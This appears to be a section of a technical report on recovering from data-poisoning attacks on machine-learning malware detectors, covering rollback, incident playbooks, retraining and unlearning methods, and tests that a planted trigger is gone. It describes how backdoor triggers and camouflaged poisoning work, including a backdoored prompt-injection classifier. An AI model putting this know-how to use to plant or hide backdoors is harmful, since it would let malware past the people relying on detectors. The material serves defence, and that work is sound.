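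The result also depends heavily on the age of the clean version. If that version missed only 8% of all malware, rollback would be worthwhile once a triggered miss was 3.4 times as harmful as an ordinary one. If it missed 20%, a triggered miss would have to be about 20 times as harmful. A team that goes back a few extra months to be sure of avoiding the poison will therefore miss more ordinary infections.

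If a rule for detecting the trigger catches every triggered file, rollback adds 693 misses a day and prevents none, so the team should keep the poisoned model. A less than perfect rule can also be enough. If it catches 90% of triggered files whichever model is running, the poisoned model with the rule misses about 505 files a day, and rolling back as well is worthwhile only if a triggered miss does more than about 83 times as much harm as an ordinary one. Once the rule catches more than about 87% of triggered files, the poisoned model with the rule misses fewer triggered files and fewer ordinary ones than the clean version without it.

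All of this assumes only one trigger, but a second could remain in the model after a successful trace. Suppose that another 100 of the 10,000 files carry an unnoticed trigger, that the poisoned model misses 95% of them too, and that the rule for the known trigger is perfect. The poisoned model now misses 490 ordinary files and 95 with the unknown trigger, while the clean version misses 1,176 ordinary files and 12 with the unknown trigger. Rollback therefore adds 686 ordinary misses and prevents 83 misses of files with the unknown trigger, so the break-even figure is about 8.3, the same as without the rule.

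The team can't count the files it is unknowingly missing, so it has to decide using a probability. If it thinks there is a 20% chance of a second trigger on this scale, rollback is worthwhile when a triggered miss does more harm than about 42 ordinary ones. But an attacker who sees the known trigger stop working may increase the scale by moving all their malware to the spare one. If 770 or more files a day carried the unknown trigger, rollback would be better even if every miss did the same harm.

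The team may be able to use both models by running the last clean version as the second detector and flagging any file that either version flags. In the original example, without any rule, the pair would miss at most 495 ordinary files and 12 triggered ones, or 507 in total, and would still give some protection against an unknown trigger. It would also produce more false positives and need more computing. If the team can accept both, this looks better than a full rollback, at least when the attacker's aim is to get malware through. Running both versions doesn't help if the supposedly clean one also contains the second trigger.

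Rolling back to an earlier model requires preparation. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, recommends keeping versions of both data and models, and lists the lack of a rollback strategy as a common mistake. It does not discuss how much an old model may miss, a problem that matters more for malware detection than for many other uses of machine learning. Nelson and colleagues also recommend checking backups for signs of compromise before restoring them. For a detector, that means comparing the stored model's fingerprint with the one recorded at its release, and running the known attack files through it. The old model also has to work with the feature-extraction software now on customers' machines.

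### What the official playbooks cover

OASIS Open, the standards body behind CoSAI, announced the framework in *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025), which lists data poisoning among the threats that traditional incident-response frameworks were not designed to handle. However, the framework's response plan covers large language models, systems that retrieve documents for them, and AI agents. It does not cover conventional malware detectors, although much of the advice still applies to them.

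For containment, CoSAI suggests isolating components, blocking malicious inputs and users, tightening filters, adding human review and returning to an earlier model. An incident commander is accountable for any decision to take a model offline. The next step is to remove the poisoned data and try to reproduce the attack. Recovery means retraining from a trusted baseline, testing against set thresholds, and restoring the service in phases with approvals and closer monitoring. CoSAI lists rollback both as containment and as a way to remove the cause, but for a malware detector it really fits only as containment, because the old version still needs replacing.

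CoSAI takes this structure from NIST's SP 800-61r3, which organises incident response under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. CoSAI lists measures for AI systems under each function. Under "respond", for example, it suggests swapping in a safe snapshot of the model. Its detailed workflow still uses the four phases of NIST's 2012 guide, from preparation to post-incident activity. NIST replaced those phases in SP 800-61r3 because recovery now often takes weeks or months, whereas responders used to finish most incidents within a day or two. NIST also left out detailed procedures because it says they change too often for a single static publication. A detector team therefore gets sound principles from NIST, such as fixing the root cause before returning a system to production, but no instructions for applying them to a model.

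CoSAI's sample playbook for poisoned training data calls for scanning the dataset for distribution shifts and odd labels, then manually reviewing it to confirm how likely poisoning is. It has no steps for preserving evidence, stopping retraining or choosing a model to run in the meantime. This is not exactly an error, because CoSAI labels it a detection playbook, but elsewhere in the framework CoSAI recommends that every playbook include containment, eradication and recovery. Its playbook for poisoned agent memory does include steps to quarantine the session and delete or relabel the bad records.

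The dataset scan may also miss the attack, as a search for statistical outliers mostly did in Shan and colleagues' malware experiment.

Microsoft gives a clearer timetable, though for AI systems that produce harmful output. It aims to reduce active harm within the first hour by blocking known bad inputs or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, it looks for broader patterns and uses automation to extend the protection to thousands of related items. Fixing the source of the problem takes longer, and Microsoft recommends a period of close monitoring after each stage. For a detector, this could mean changing cloud verdicts in the first hour and deploying a trigger rule or a second detector within a day. Microsoft reports no results from real incidents, so these times are targets that a team should test in a drill.

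Newer official documents do not cover the problem either. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October, deals with AI agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. The agencies do not treat the actions of a deliberately backdoored model as the primary cause of such incidents. That same month, the lawyer Hengesbaugh (2026) still recommended CoSAI's framework in *Thought for the week* and noted that few organisations had updated their response plans for AI.

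NIST intends to publish more guidance. At a workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon named data poisoning among the attacks that updated response practices should address (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the revision of SP 800-61 as future work.

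## Rebuilding the detector: retraining and unlearning

While interim protection limits the harm, the team builds the replacement, either by training a new model without the attacker's samples or by using unlearning to alter the poisoned one.

In symbols, let *D* be the training data, *P* the poison set and *A* the training procedure. The poisoned detector is *A*(*D*), and the team wants *A*(*D* \ *P*), the model that the same procedure produces from everything except the poison. An unlearning method *U* takes the poisoned model, the training data and *F*, the samples that the team has identified as poisoned, and aims for

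*U*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *F*) ≈ *A*(*D* \ *P*)

An unlearned detector has to behave like one retrained without *F*, the set of samples to remove, but it doesn't need the same parameters, because training involves chance and even two runs on the same data end with different ones. Most unlearning methods come from privacy research, where people ask a company to delete their data and the company knows exactly which samples to remove. After a poisoning attack, *F* probably lacks some of the poisoned files and includes some clean ones.

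The evidence on these methods comes mainly from image classifiers and text models, plus one study of power-grid controllers, so the reported figures are only a rough guide to how the methods would perform on a malware or spam detector.

### Retraining without the poison set

To retrain the detector, the team needs the complete training data, the list of poisoned samples, and the original training software and settings. It deletes the listed samples, or corrects their labels if that is all the attacker changed, and trains a new model from scratch. It should also recheck any labels that came from the poisoned detector's verdicts, and add verified samples of malware that appeared while retraining was on hold. The new model's scores won't match the old one's, so the team has to choose the threshold again.

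Privacy researchers often treat full retraining as impractical because a company may get deletion requests all the time. A security team only has to retrain once per attack, which is easier to justify, though it's harder for a vendor that normally updates its detector incrementally. For detectors made of decision trees, full retraining may be the only practical choice, since most of the faster unlearning methods need gradients.

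Retraining can fail when the list of poisoned samples is incomplete. The new model learns from any poisoned samples left in the data, and even a few can be enough to plant the same trigger again.

### Restarting from an earlier checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in its training. The team loads one from before the poison entered and repeats the later training without the poisoned samples. If the vendor updates its detector incrementally, the last clean version can serve as the checkpoint. Suppose the vendor builds a new version weekly, version 41 is the last clean one, and the team confirms the attack after version 48. The team loads version 41 and repeats seven updates. It doesn't have to retrain on the older data that went into version 41.

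Restoring an earlier checkpoint does not work for a model that the vendor trains from scratch on one fixed dataset. Training passes through all the data many times and reaches the poisoned data in the first pass, so a checkpoint from halfway through is already poisoned.

Haider, Nadeem and Rahman (2026) tested something close to the best case in *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems*. They trained neural networks to control car chargers and solar inverters on a simulated power grid, and corrupted the labels only in training rounds 900 to 949. Restarting from round 899 and repeating the 50 rounds took two seconds for the charger controller. The poisoned controllers broke physical limits on 34.2% of test inputs, compared with 2.8% after the restart and 0.9% after full retraining.

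The restart requires an unaltered checkpoint from before the poisoning began. Haider and colleagues point out that operators may not discover an attack until weeks or months later, when the right checkpoint has expired or the attacker has altered it. If the team picks a checkpoint that is even slightly too recent, every version rebuilt from it will carry the poison.

### Training on separate shards

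In sharded training, the vendor splits the data into parts called shards, trains a separate model on each and combines the models' outputs by averaging or voting. If poison turns up in one shard, the team removes the poisoned data and retrains only that shard's model. With ten equal shards, this takes about a tenth of the work of retraining every model. The vendor must have set this up before the attack, because a team can't split a model that has already learned from all the data.

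Haider and colleagues used four shards and let the attacker reach only one. Repairing the charger controller took 39 seconds, and violations across both types of controller fell to 3.9%. An attacker who uploads files to a shared feed would probably reach many more shards. If the vendor assigns *k* poisoned files to *N* shards at random, the expected number of clean shards is

*N*(1 − 1/*N*)*ᵏ*

In one of Lan and colleagues' experiments, 328 spoofed apps were enough to damage an Android malware detector. If that many files were spread at random over 100 shards, only about four shards would stay clean, so defenders would have to retrain almost everything. Giving each data source its own shard would confine the poison, but each model would then learn from a narrower range of files.

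Sharding can also make the detector less accurate from the start, since each model is trained on less data. In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) compared 23 unlearning methods, mostly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images. Before they removed any data, their ordinary model classified 93.2% of test images correctly and their sharded one 83.8%.

Sharding may not save time. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) poisoned text-summarisation models and tried to repair them using ten shards, which took 22 minutes, compared with 18 for full retraining. A tenth of the training data was poisoned, so every shard probably contained poisoned examples and had to be retrained.

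### Approximate unlearning by gradient ascent

Approximate unlearning edits the poisoned model without repeating its training. Gradient ascent is one of the simplest methods. Training normally changes a model's parameters in small steps that lower the loss, which makes the model more confident in the labels of its training data. Gradient ascent takes steps in the opposite direction, using only the poisoned samples:

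*θ*ₜ₊₁ = *θ*ₜ + *η* ∇*L*(*θ*ₜ)

Here *θ*ₜ stands for the parameters after step *t*, *L* is the average loss on the identified poison, and *η* sets the size of each step. Thota and Nilizadeh applied it to their summarisation models as follows:

1. Take a batch of 16 poisoned samples and calculate which change to the parameters would raise the loss on them fastest.
2. Move the parameters a very small distance in that direction, with *η* set to 0.00001.
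3. After every ten steps, measure the quality of the model's summaries on 500 clean documents.
4. If quality has fallen below 95% of its original level, return to the previous saved copy and stop.
5. Otherwise continue, up to a maximum of 50 steps.

The check on clean data matters because the loss has no upper limit. Suppose a detector gives a piece of malware a score of 0.02, and the attacker has labeled it "harmless". A common loss for that label is −ln(1 − score), which is 0.02 in this case. As gradient ascent raises the score, the loss reaches 0.69 at a score of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.99. Without the check, gradient ascent would keep raising the loss long after the detector had classified the file correctly, changing parameters that the detector needs for other files.

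Thota and Nilizadeh's unlearning method removed the planted behaviour in 85.3% of cases on average, compared with 100% for retraining. They report a four- to sixfold saving over full retraining, but their timings don't support that. Unlearning took 14 minutes and retraining took 18, not counting the 14 minutes spent finding the poison, which both methods require. The saving was larger for their biggest language models, where unlearning took about eight minutes and retraining took several hours.

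Gradient ascent is less suitable when the poisoned samples have correct labels, as in Shan and colleagues' malware experiment. Raising the loss on harmless programs that contain the trigger teaches the detector to call them malicious. That might break the link between the trigger and the "harmless" classification, but it could also make the detector flag ordinary software.

A model can also behave badly after unlearning the poison. When Haider and colleagues used plain gradient ascent followed by training on clean data, their controllers stopped reproducing the attacker's labels and regained most of their accuracy, but still broke physical limits on 18.7% of test inputs. Adding a penalty for breaking those limits cut this to 1.4%. Malware detection has no physical laws to build into such a penalty, but a team could penalise errors on files whose labels it has verified.

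### Eight methods given the whole poison set

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight approximate unlearning methods on a CIFAR-10 image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model that they trained to judge whether film reviews were positive. They gave each method every poisoned sample, which a real team could rarely do, and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training.

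One of their attacks lowered the image classifier's overall accuracy. The table gives its accuracy after ten training passes through the data with each method.

| Method | What it does | Accuracy with 750 poisoned images | Accuracy with 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves the poisoned model as it is | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Gradient descent | Trains further on the remaining data | 87.7% | 86.7% |
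| Noisy gradient descent | Does the same, with random noise in each step | 10% | 10% |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the poison | 10% | 10% |
| NegGrad+ | Raises the loss on the poison and lowers it on the rest | 10% | 10% |
| SCRUB | Trains a copy to imitate the old model except on the poison | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| CFk | Trains only the last few layers further | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| EUk | Resets the last few layers and trains them again | 49.9% | 43.3% |
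| Selective Synaptic Dampening | Shrinks the parameters that matter most to the poison | Not given | Not given |
| Retraining | Trains a new model without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |

The dataset has ten categories, so 10% is no better than guessing. Two of the methods left the model working but less accurate than the poisoned one. Training further on clean data did best and came within three percentage points of retraining. The paper's text calls SCRUB a complete failure against this attack, which seems too harsh because SCRUB recovered most of the lost accuracy.

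Pawelczyk and colleagues also tried three subtler attacks:

- In a targeted attack on the image classifier, they slightly altered 750 training images to make the model misclassify one chosen image. This worked for only about 30% of the images they chose, so the results cover only those.
- In a trigger attack on GPT-2, they changed the labels of 355 training reviews that contained the word "Disney".
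- In the third, they added faint random noise to some of the training data for both models. The noise doesn't make a model misbehave, but it leaves a trace in the parameters that researchers can measure.

None of the eight methods fully removed any of these. Further training on clean data, which had worked so well against the general attack, did almost nothing against the targeted one. Gradient ascent partly removed the targeted attack and the noise from the image classifier, but lowered its accuracy by well over ten percentage points. Noisy gradient descent was the best method for removing the noise from the image classifier while keeping its accuracy. Even so, in one example it reduced the measured trace only from 0.35 to 0.23, where complete removal would give zero. On film reviews, it lowered accuracy by about ten points.

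The noise result matters least to a security team, because a harmless trace doesn't let malware through. Pawelczyk and colleagues put no limit on how much the general attack could change each image, and they say such attacks may not be realistic, so that result also deserves some caution.

One of their two explanations for the failures is that poison moves a model's parameters much further than the same amount of clean data does, so undoing it takes more steps than the computing budget allows. They checked this by training a simple classifier with and without the poison and measuring the distance between the two sets of parameters.

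The other explanation is that the poison pushes the parameters in a direction that clean data barely affects, so further training on clean data hardly pushes them back. In a small linear model, the change needed to remove the poison was almost at right angles to the change that clean data produced. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence comes from models far simpler than those the methods failed to repair.

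The MUBox results look much better. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei put a small patch on 5,000 training images, a tenth of the data, and labelled them all as one category. Given the full list of these images, all but five of the methods they tried removed the trigger and kept the model accurate. Swapping labels between pairs of categories was harder to undo. Several methods restored accuracy on new images but still reproduced many of the wrong labels in the poison set.

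### When part of the poison set is missing

A team that relies on tracing will usually miss some of the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of this by poisoning 1% of an image dataset and revealing between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images to each method. The trigger was a few white pixels in the corner of an image. Retraining without the revealed images brought no improvement when less than 80% of the poison was revealed, and even at 80% it didn't remove the trigger's effect. In CIFAR-10, the 100 poisoned images left among 50,000 were enough to plant the trigger again.

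Selective Synaptic Dampening removed the same trigger with only 10% of the poison known. It does no further training. For each parameter *i*, it estimates how sensitive the model's output is to that parameter, first on the known poison (*Fᵢ*) and then on the training data as a whole (*Dᵢ*). If *Fᵢ* is more than *α* times *Dᵢ*, it shrinks the parameter:

*θᵢ* ← *θᵢ* × min(*λDᵢ*/*Fᵢ*, 1)

The values of *α* and *λ* control how many parameters the method changes and by how much. With *λ* set to 1, a parameter that is 800 times as important for the discovered poison as for the full training data shrinks to 1/800 of its size. The undiscovered poison is still in the training data, but there is too little of it to affect *Dᵢ* much. Because the method doesn't train on that data again, the model can't relearn the trigger from it.

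The repair lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on ordinary images by 8.9 percentage points. The method also failed completely when Goel and colleagues swapped labels between cats and dogs. They found that the pixel trigger relied heavily on a few parameters, with sensitivity ratios of up to about 800, while the swapped labels produced no ratio above 200. Shrinking a few parameters can disable a trigger stored in them, but it does little to correct an error that involves the whole model.

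They also ran the trigger test on medical scans with two possible labels, which is closer to a detector's choice between malicious and harmless. Selective Synaptic Dampening again worked when little of the poison was known, while retraining again needed most of it to be known. SCRUB did well here after doing poorly with ten categories, because with only two labels, moving away from the wrong one leaves the right one. These results are mildly encouraging for detectors, but the images still had a simple pixel trigger.

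In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) improved Selective Synaptic Dampening by making its sensitivity estimates less prone to extreme values, so the method shrinks fewer parameters by mistake. They also replaced the usual search for settings with a stopping rule. Their program shrinks more and more parameters until the model's predictions match the training labels on only a fifth as many known poisoned images as at first.

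They repeated Goel and colleagues' trigger tests with different shares of the poisoned images revealed, then averaged the results across those shares. The last column shows the results when they revealed only one poisoned image.

| Method | Triggered images corrected | Change in ordinary accuracy (points) | Corrected with one known sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18.2% | 0 | 18.2% |
| Retraining | 40.7% | +0.04 | 19.5% |
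| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 83.4% | −5.7 | 18.2% |
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.4 | 68.0% |

For a typical CIFAR-10 test, Potion took 11 seconds and retraining took 141 seconds. The single-sample result is impressive, though it varied a lot between tests.

The stopping rule assumes that most poisoned samples have wrong labels. If the labels are correct, a repaired model should still predict them, so the program would keep shrinking parameters until it damaged the model. Schoepf and colleagues stop at a fifth to allow for some correctly labelled poison. That allowance would not help against an attack like the one in Shan and colleagues' malware experiment, where every label was correct.

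The number of poisoned samples a team finds can also be a misleading measure of whether it has removed the attack. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) took a single misclassified image, blurred or rotated it and changed its label, then looked for training images whose estimated influence on the mistake dropped sharply. For a targeted attack called Witches' Brew, this method found only 19% of the poisoned images, but retraining without them ended the attack. When the researchers instead removed the other 81%, the attack still worked every time. A different attack, which spread a faint pattern across the whole image, worked until they had removed nearly all of its poisoned images.

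### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the kind of attack. A model can learn a simple trigger from very few samples, so removing most of the poisoned samples may change nothing. When the poison causes general errors instead, each sample adds a little harm, so removing some of them helps the model partly recover. Goel and colleagues saw this with the swapped cat and dog labels, where retraining worked steadily better as they revealed more of the poison. Thota and Nilizadeh, whose attacks also didn't use triggers, report full recovery from retraining even though their search had missed roughly a tenth of the poison.

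The studies also used different triggers. Goel and colleagues, Schoepf and colleagues and the MUBox researchers all removed a visible patch or a few white pixels. Pawelczyk and colleagues used subtler attacks, which they think explains why Selective Synaptic Dampening failed in their tests after succeeding in others. They also made the task harder by limiting unlearning to 10% of the computing used for the original training. A team replacing a detector could allow far more than that, but then it might as well retrain.

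A malware trigger such as the 128-feature pattern in Shan and colleagues' experiment doesn't clearly resemble either a white patch or the subtler image attacks. The image results therefore don't show whether a detector would store the trigger in a few parameters, as Selective Synaptic Dampening requires.

Retraining, or restarting from a clean checkpoint, therefore looks like the best default for a security detector. Because leftover poison does so much damage, the team should remove more than the samples it is sure about, perhaps everything the suspicious source supplied during the attack. Losing clean data does fairly little harm to a retrained model. In the CIFAR-10 test of Witches' Brew, Li and colleagues discarded roughly 2,800 clean images along with the poison, and accuracy was about one percentage point lower than when they discarded only poisoned images. Selective Synaptic Dampening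 and SCRUB lost much more accuracy when the removal list contained many clean samples. Even one point could be too much for a detector that must keep false positives extremely rare, so the team should compare a narrow and a broad removal before choosing.

If the retrained detector still mislabels the known attack files, some of the poison remains. The team can trace the mistake again in the new model, remove what it finds and retrain. Each round requires a full training run. Potion could be useful when the team has only a handful of confirmed poisoned samples, probably as a temporary repair while it searches for the rest.

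### When removing data activates an attack

Research on camouflaged poisoning shows that removing an attacker's samples can activate an attack, whereas everything above assumes that removal is safe, even if incomplete. In this attack, the attacker plants two groups of samples. One teaches the model an error, and the other, the camouflage, cancels it out. The model behaves normally until someone removes the camouflage.

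Suppose an attacker supplies 300 malicious files that contain a trigger and gets them labelled harmless, then supplies 300 similar files with the same trigger, correctly labelled. The detector learns no firm link between the trigger and either label. Later the attacker asks the vendor to delete the second group, perhaps by claiming that the files contain private data. The vendor retrains without them, and the detector learns to associate the trigger with the harmless label.

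More thorough unlearning doesn't help against this. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that attacks on the unlearning process can succeed even when the method is mathematically guaranteed, because the guarantee is only that the resulting model will be equivalent to one trained on the remaining data. The attacker wants that model. A team can reduce the risk by removing everything from a suspicious source together, including the samples that look correct. It should also be wary of outside requests to delete particular files, especially during an incident.

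### Detectors trained by several organisations

When several organisations train one detector without sharing their data, the server can exclude a malicious participant and restart training with the others. This is a larger-scale version of retraining without the poison set, and every honest organisation has to repeat its share of the work.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a faster method in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*. The server keeps the last ten changes from each malicious participant. It averages them, uses a small clean dataset to estimate the most harmful version of the average change, and applies a correction designed to cancel it. The server applies this correction only for the first ten rounds, while the honest participants continue training until they finish.

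In their main test, 6 of 20 participants had planted a trigger in an image classifier. The repair took 124 seconds and left an attack success rate of 0.5%, while retraining took 406 seconds and left a rate of 0.3%. After the repair, the rate also stayed below 3% on a harder image dataset and on news articles. However, Zhao and colleagues assume that the server has already identified every malicious participant. If one remains, it can keep poisoning the model during the repair. Excluding an organisation also removes its clean data, which may be a real loss if it was itself a victim and supplied malware samples that nobody else had.

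## Testing that the poison's effect is gone

A detector can do well on ordinary files and still respond to the attacker's trigger, so accuracy on ordinary files alone can't show that the poison's effect is gone. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) planted a small white patch as a trigger in an image classifier and then repaired the classifier in several ways. The poisoned model and one of the repaired models both classified 92.8% of ordinary test images correctly, but the attack succeeded on 94.6% of triggered images with the poisoned model and on 1.0% with the repaired one. Poisoned language models also behave normally under almost all conditions, according to Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026).

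The team therefore has to test the trigger directly and check that the new detector still catches the malware the old one caught.

### Test data the attacker could not reach

Researchers usually get their test data by splitting one collection at random. Ghiani and colleagues, for example, trained on 80% of the apps from each three-month period and tested on the other 20%. If an attacker has poisoned the collection, a random 80/20 split puts about a fifth of the poison in the test set.

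Poisoned files in the test set can make the poisoned detector look better than its replacement. Suppose a test set of 10,000 files includes 100 pieces of malware that carry the trigger and the false label "harmless". Both detectors classify 95% of the other 9,900 files correctly. The poisoned detector also classifies all 100 triggered files as harmless, which matches their false labels, so it scores 95.05%. The replacement correctly classifies them as malicious and scores 94.05%, so a team that looked only at the scores would reject it.

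No study seems to have tested how best to choose test data after a poisoning attack, so this advice is based on reasoning. One good source is the dataset used to build the last clean version, if the team keeps part of it out of the replacement's training. That dataset contains no recent malware, so the team also needs newer files from places the attacker couldn't influence, such as harmless programs obtained directly from their developers and malware that its own analysts recovered from break-ins. Analysts should label these files without relying on the poisoned detector or on shared antivirus verdicts. The test set may be small, but a few thousand files with trustworthy labels are more useful here than a million from the poisoned feed.

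### Running attack inputs through the new detector

If the team knows the trigger, it can measure the attack success rate as follows:

1. Collect malicious files from many families, leaving out any that the team used for the repair.
2. Run them through the new detector and count how many it misses.
3. Add the trigger to each file and check that the file still works as malware.
4. Run the altered files through the detector and count the misses again.
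5. Do the same with a model that never learned from the poison.

The comparison with a clean model matters because a trigger can fool that model too. The trigger in Shan and colleagues' malware experiment consisted of features that a model uses to recognise harmless software, so it might make any detector somewhat more likely to label a file harmless. Suppose the clean model misses 90 of 1,000 malicious files without the trigger and 150 with it. If the new detector misses 50 without the trigger and 105 with it, the trigger adds about the same number of misses to both, and there is no sign of remaining poison. If the new detector instead misses 400 with the trigger, the poison almost certainly still affects it.

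For most teams, the obvious comparison model is the last clean version. It will miss more recent malware, so the team should compare the increase in misses as well as the totals. Another option is a small model trained only on data the team fully trusts.

The number of test files limits what a good result can prove. If none of *n* attack files gets past the detector, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is 1% for 300 files. This limit assumes that the test files resemble those the attacker will use, so the team should vary them.

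A poisoned model may respond to triggers the attacker never planted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found this while looking for unrelated triggers to use as controls. After they blended one noise image into the training pictures, a different noise image fooled the poisoned model on 99.9% of pictures and a clean model on 0.0%. Replacing the white patch with a checkerboard fooled the poisoned model on only 12.7% of pictures, compared with 1.8% for a clean model.

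*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* describes a poisoned classifier meant to detect prompt injection, which is text written to hijack a language model. The trigger was a reference to an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. Any RFC number activated the backdoor, but references to ISO or NIST standards did not. A team that tested only ISO references would have wrongly concluded that the model was clean.

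For a malware trigger made of many features, the team could test files with half of the features, different subsets, and close substitutes. It should save some of these variants for the final test and not use them during the repair. Otherwise, the team may keep adjusting the detector until it handles those particular files but still misses others.

### Why outputs cannot prove forgetting

Even a perfect result on attack inputs can't show that the model has forgotten the trigger. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved this for any score calculated from a model's outputs. In their proof, they construct a model that behaves exactly like a repaired one but still contains everything the poisoned one learned.

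Suppose the repaired model *g* turns a file *x* into a list of internal features *h*(*x*), multiplies them by weights *V* and adds a constant *b* to get its answer. Let *p*(*x*) be the internal features of the poisoned model. A combined model can calculate both lists and give the second one a weight of zero:

*V* · *h*(*x*) + 0 · *p*(*x*) + *b* = *g*(*x*)

The combined model gives the same answer as *g* for every possible file, so no one can distinguish the two by testing their answers. But the combined model still contains the poisoned features, and changing the zero weights could reconnect them.

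This matters less to a security team than to a company that has to delete someone's private data. A detector that gave the right answer for every possible file would be safe to run, whatever it stored inside. But the team can only test a tiny share of possible files, and it will keep training the detector. If it does so incrementally and some of the poison is still in the data, a stored trigger could quickly start working again.

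### Testing how quickly the trigger returns

A relearning test measures this risk. The team trains a copy of the repaired detector on a few poisoned samples and tracks how fast the attack success rate rises. It does the same with a model that was never trained on poisoned data. If the repaired model learns the trigger much faster, it probably still had most of the trigger stored. The team then deletes both retrained models.

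Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried this on image classifiers after poisoning 1% of the training data, or 450 images. They gave each repair method only 45 of those images. One method, which they call a projection edit, changes a single layer to remove the patterns that distinguish the known poisoned images from clean ones. Another, SalUn, gives the known poisoned images random labels and retrains the parameters that matter most to the poison. In the relearning test, each training step used 120 clean images and 8 poisoned ones. The table gives the average attack success rate over five runs.

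| Trigger | Model | Before | After 1 step | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | Never poisoned | 1% | 1% | 4% | 20% |
| White patch | Projection edit | 1% | 3% | 98% | 99% |
| White patch | SalUn | 0% | 1% | 87% | 91% |
| Blended noise | Never poisoned | 0% | 1% | 88% | 98% |
| Blended noise | Projection edit | 9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended noise | SalUn | 0% | 0% | 50% | 88% |
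| Slight warping | Never poisoned | 1% | 2% | 8% | 49% |
| Slight warping | Projection edit | 6% | 10% | 66% | 91% |
| Slight warping | SalUn | 2% | 2% | 6% | 38% |

For the white patch, both repaired models looked clean at first but relearned the trigger within five training steps, while the clean model barely responded. For the noise trigger, the attack worked 88% of the time after five steps even on the clean model. Testing a clean model is essential because a team that tested only at that point, without a comparison, could mistake ordinary fast learning for a hidden trigger.

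A second test suggests that SalUn left the trigger in the earlier layers of its models, and that ten steps of ordinary training were too few to reconnect it. SalUn had appeared to pass the first test with the noise and warping triggers because its models relearned them no faster than the clean model over those ten steps. In the second test, the researchers froze all the layers except the last, then trained a new last layer on the full poisoned dataset. This restored the attack to between 80% and 100% in SalUn's models for all three triggers. In clean models, the same training produced 58% for the noise trigger and about 2% for the other two.

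A thorough repair can pass the relearning test. When the researchers used the 45 known images to search for more of the poison, removed what they found and retrained from scratch, the attack success rate fell to 1.0% for the patch trigger and 0.2% for the noise trigger. Both models then relearned their triggers about as slowly as clean models did. With the warping trigger, the search found only 68% of the remaining poison and the attack still worked 17.1% of the time, so the direct test was enough to show that the repair had failed.

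All of these results come from image classifiers, and nobody seems to have run the same tests on a security detector. The proportion of poison in the relearning batches was also about six times that in the original training data, so a trigger might return more slowly during a real update. The tests require a neural network, so they can't be run on detectors made of decision trees.

For a team that retrains from scratch, the direct test with varied attack inputs is probably more important, because a new model contains the trigger only if some poison was left in its data. The relearning test is most useful after unlearning, which starts from the poisoned model's parameters. If an unlearned detector fails the relearning test, the team could still release it as a temporary measure, but shouldn't build later versions on it.

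### Checking adapters for language models

Some detectors consist of a general language model and an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that prepares the model for one task. The most common kind is LoRA, and teams often download such adapters from public collections. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. A team could use this kind of screening on adapters from outside and on one it has rebuilt itself.

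*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a check that looks for unusual patterns in an adapter's parameters, without running the model or knowing the trigger. For each of three language models, the researchers calibrated the check on 400 harmless adapters and also used 100 poisoned ones. It then correctly classified every adapter in a separate test set. Such a check could in principle detect a backdoor whose trigger tracing had missed.

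The calibration is a practical obstacle, though, because a team with one detector is unlikely to have hundreds of harmless adapters for the same language model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* found that its own check of the parameters worked only for the language model used to calibrate it. A check of the adapters' behaviour transferred to other models without retuning, so it looks like the better choice for most teams. Neither kind of check applies to an ordinary malware classifier, which has no adapter.

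### Malware that the new detector no longer catches

Removing the poison doesn't guarantee that the new detector is as good as the old one on other files. A negative flip is a sample that the old model labelled correctly and the new one labels wrongly. For *N* test samples, the negative flip rate is

NFR = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*f*_new(*xᵢ*) ≠ *yᵢ* and *f*_old(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ*]

Here *yᵢ* is the true label of sample *xᵢ*, and the bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. A positive flip is a sample that the old model got wrong and the new model gets right. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so it can be small even when both rates are high.

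Ghiani and colleagues illustrate this with two possible updates to the same model, tested on ten samples. Both updates change the average accuracy by the same amount, but one causes a single negative flip and the other causes three. If accuracy stayed the same, for example, the first update would have corrected one old mistake and the second three. Corrections elsewhere don't help a customer whose machine gets infected by malware that the product used to stop.

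Some negative flips are normal even when the data stays the same. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting parameters. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those disagreements were negative flips, switching from one model to the other would produce a negative flip rate of 5.2%. A team that retrains its detector from scratch should therefore expect some negative flips. It can estimate the normal rate by training twice on the same clean data and comparing the two models.

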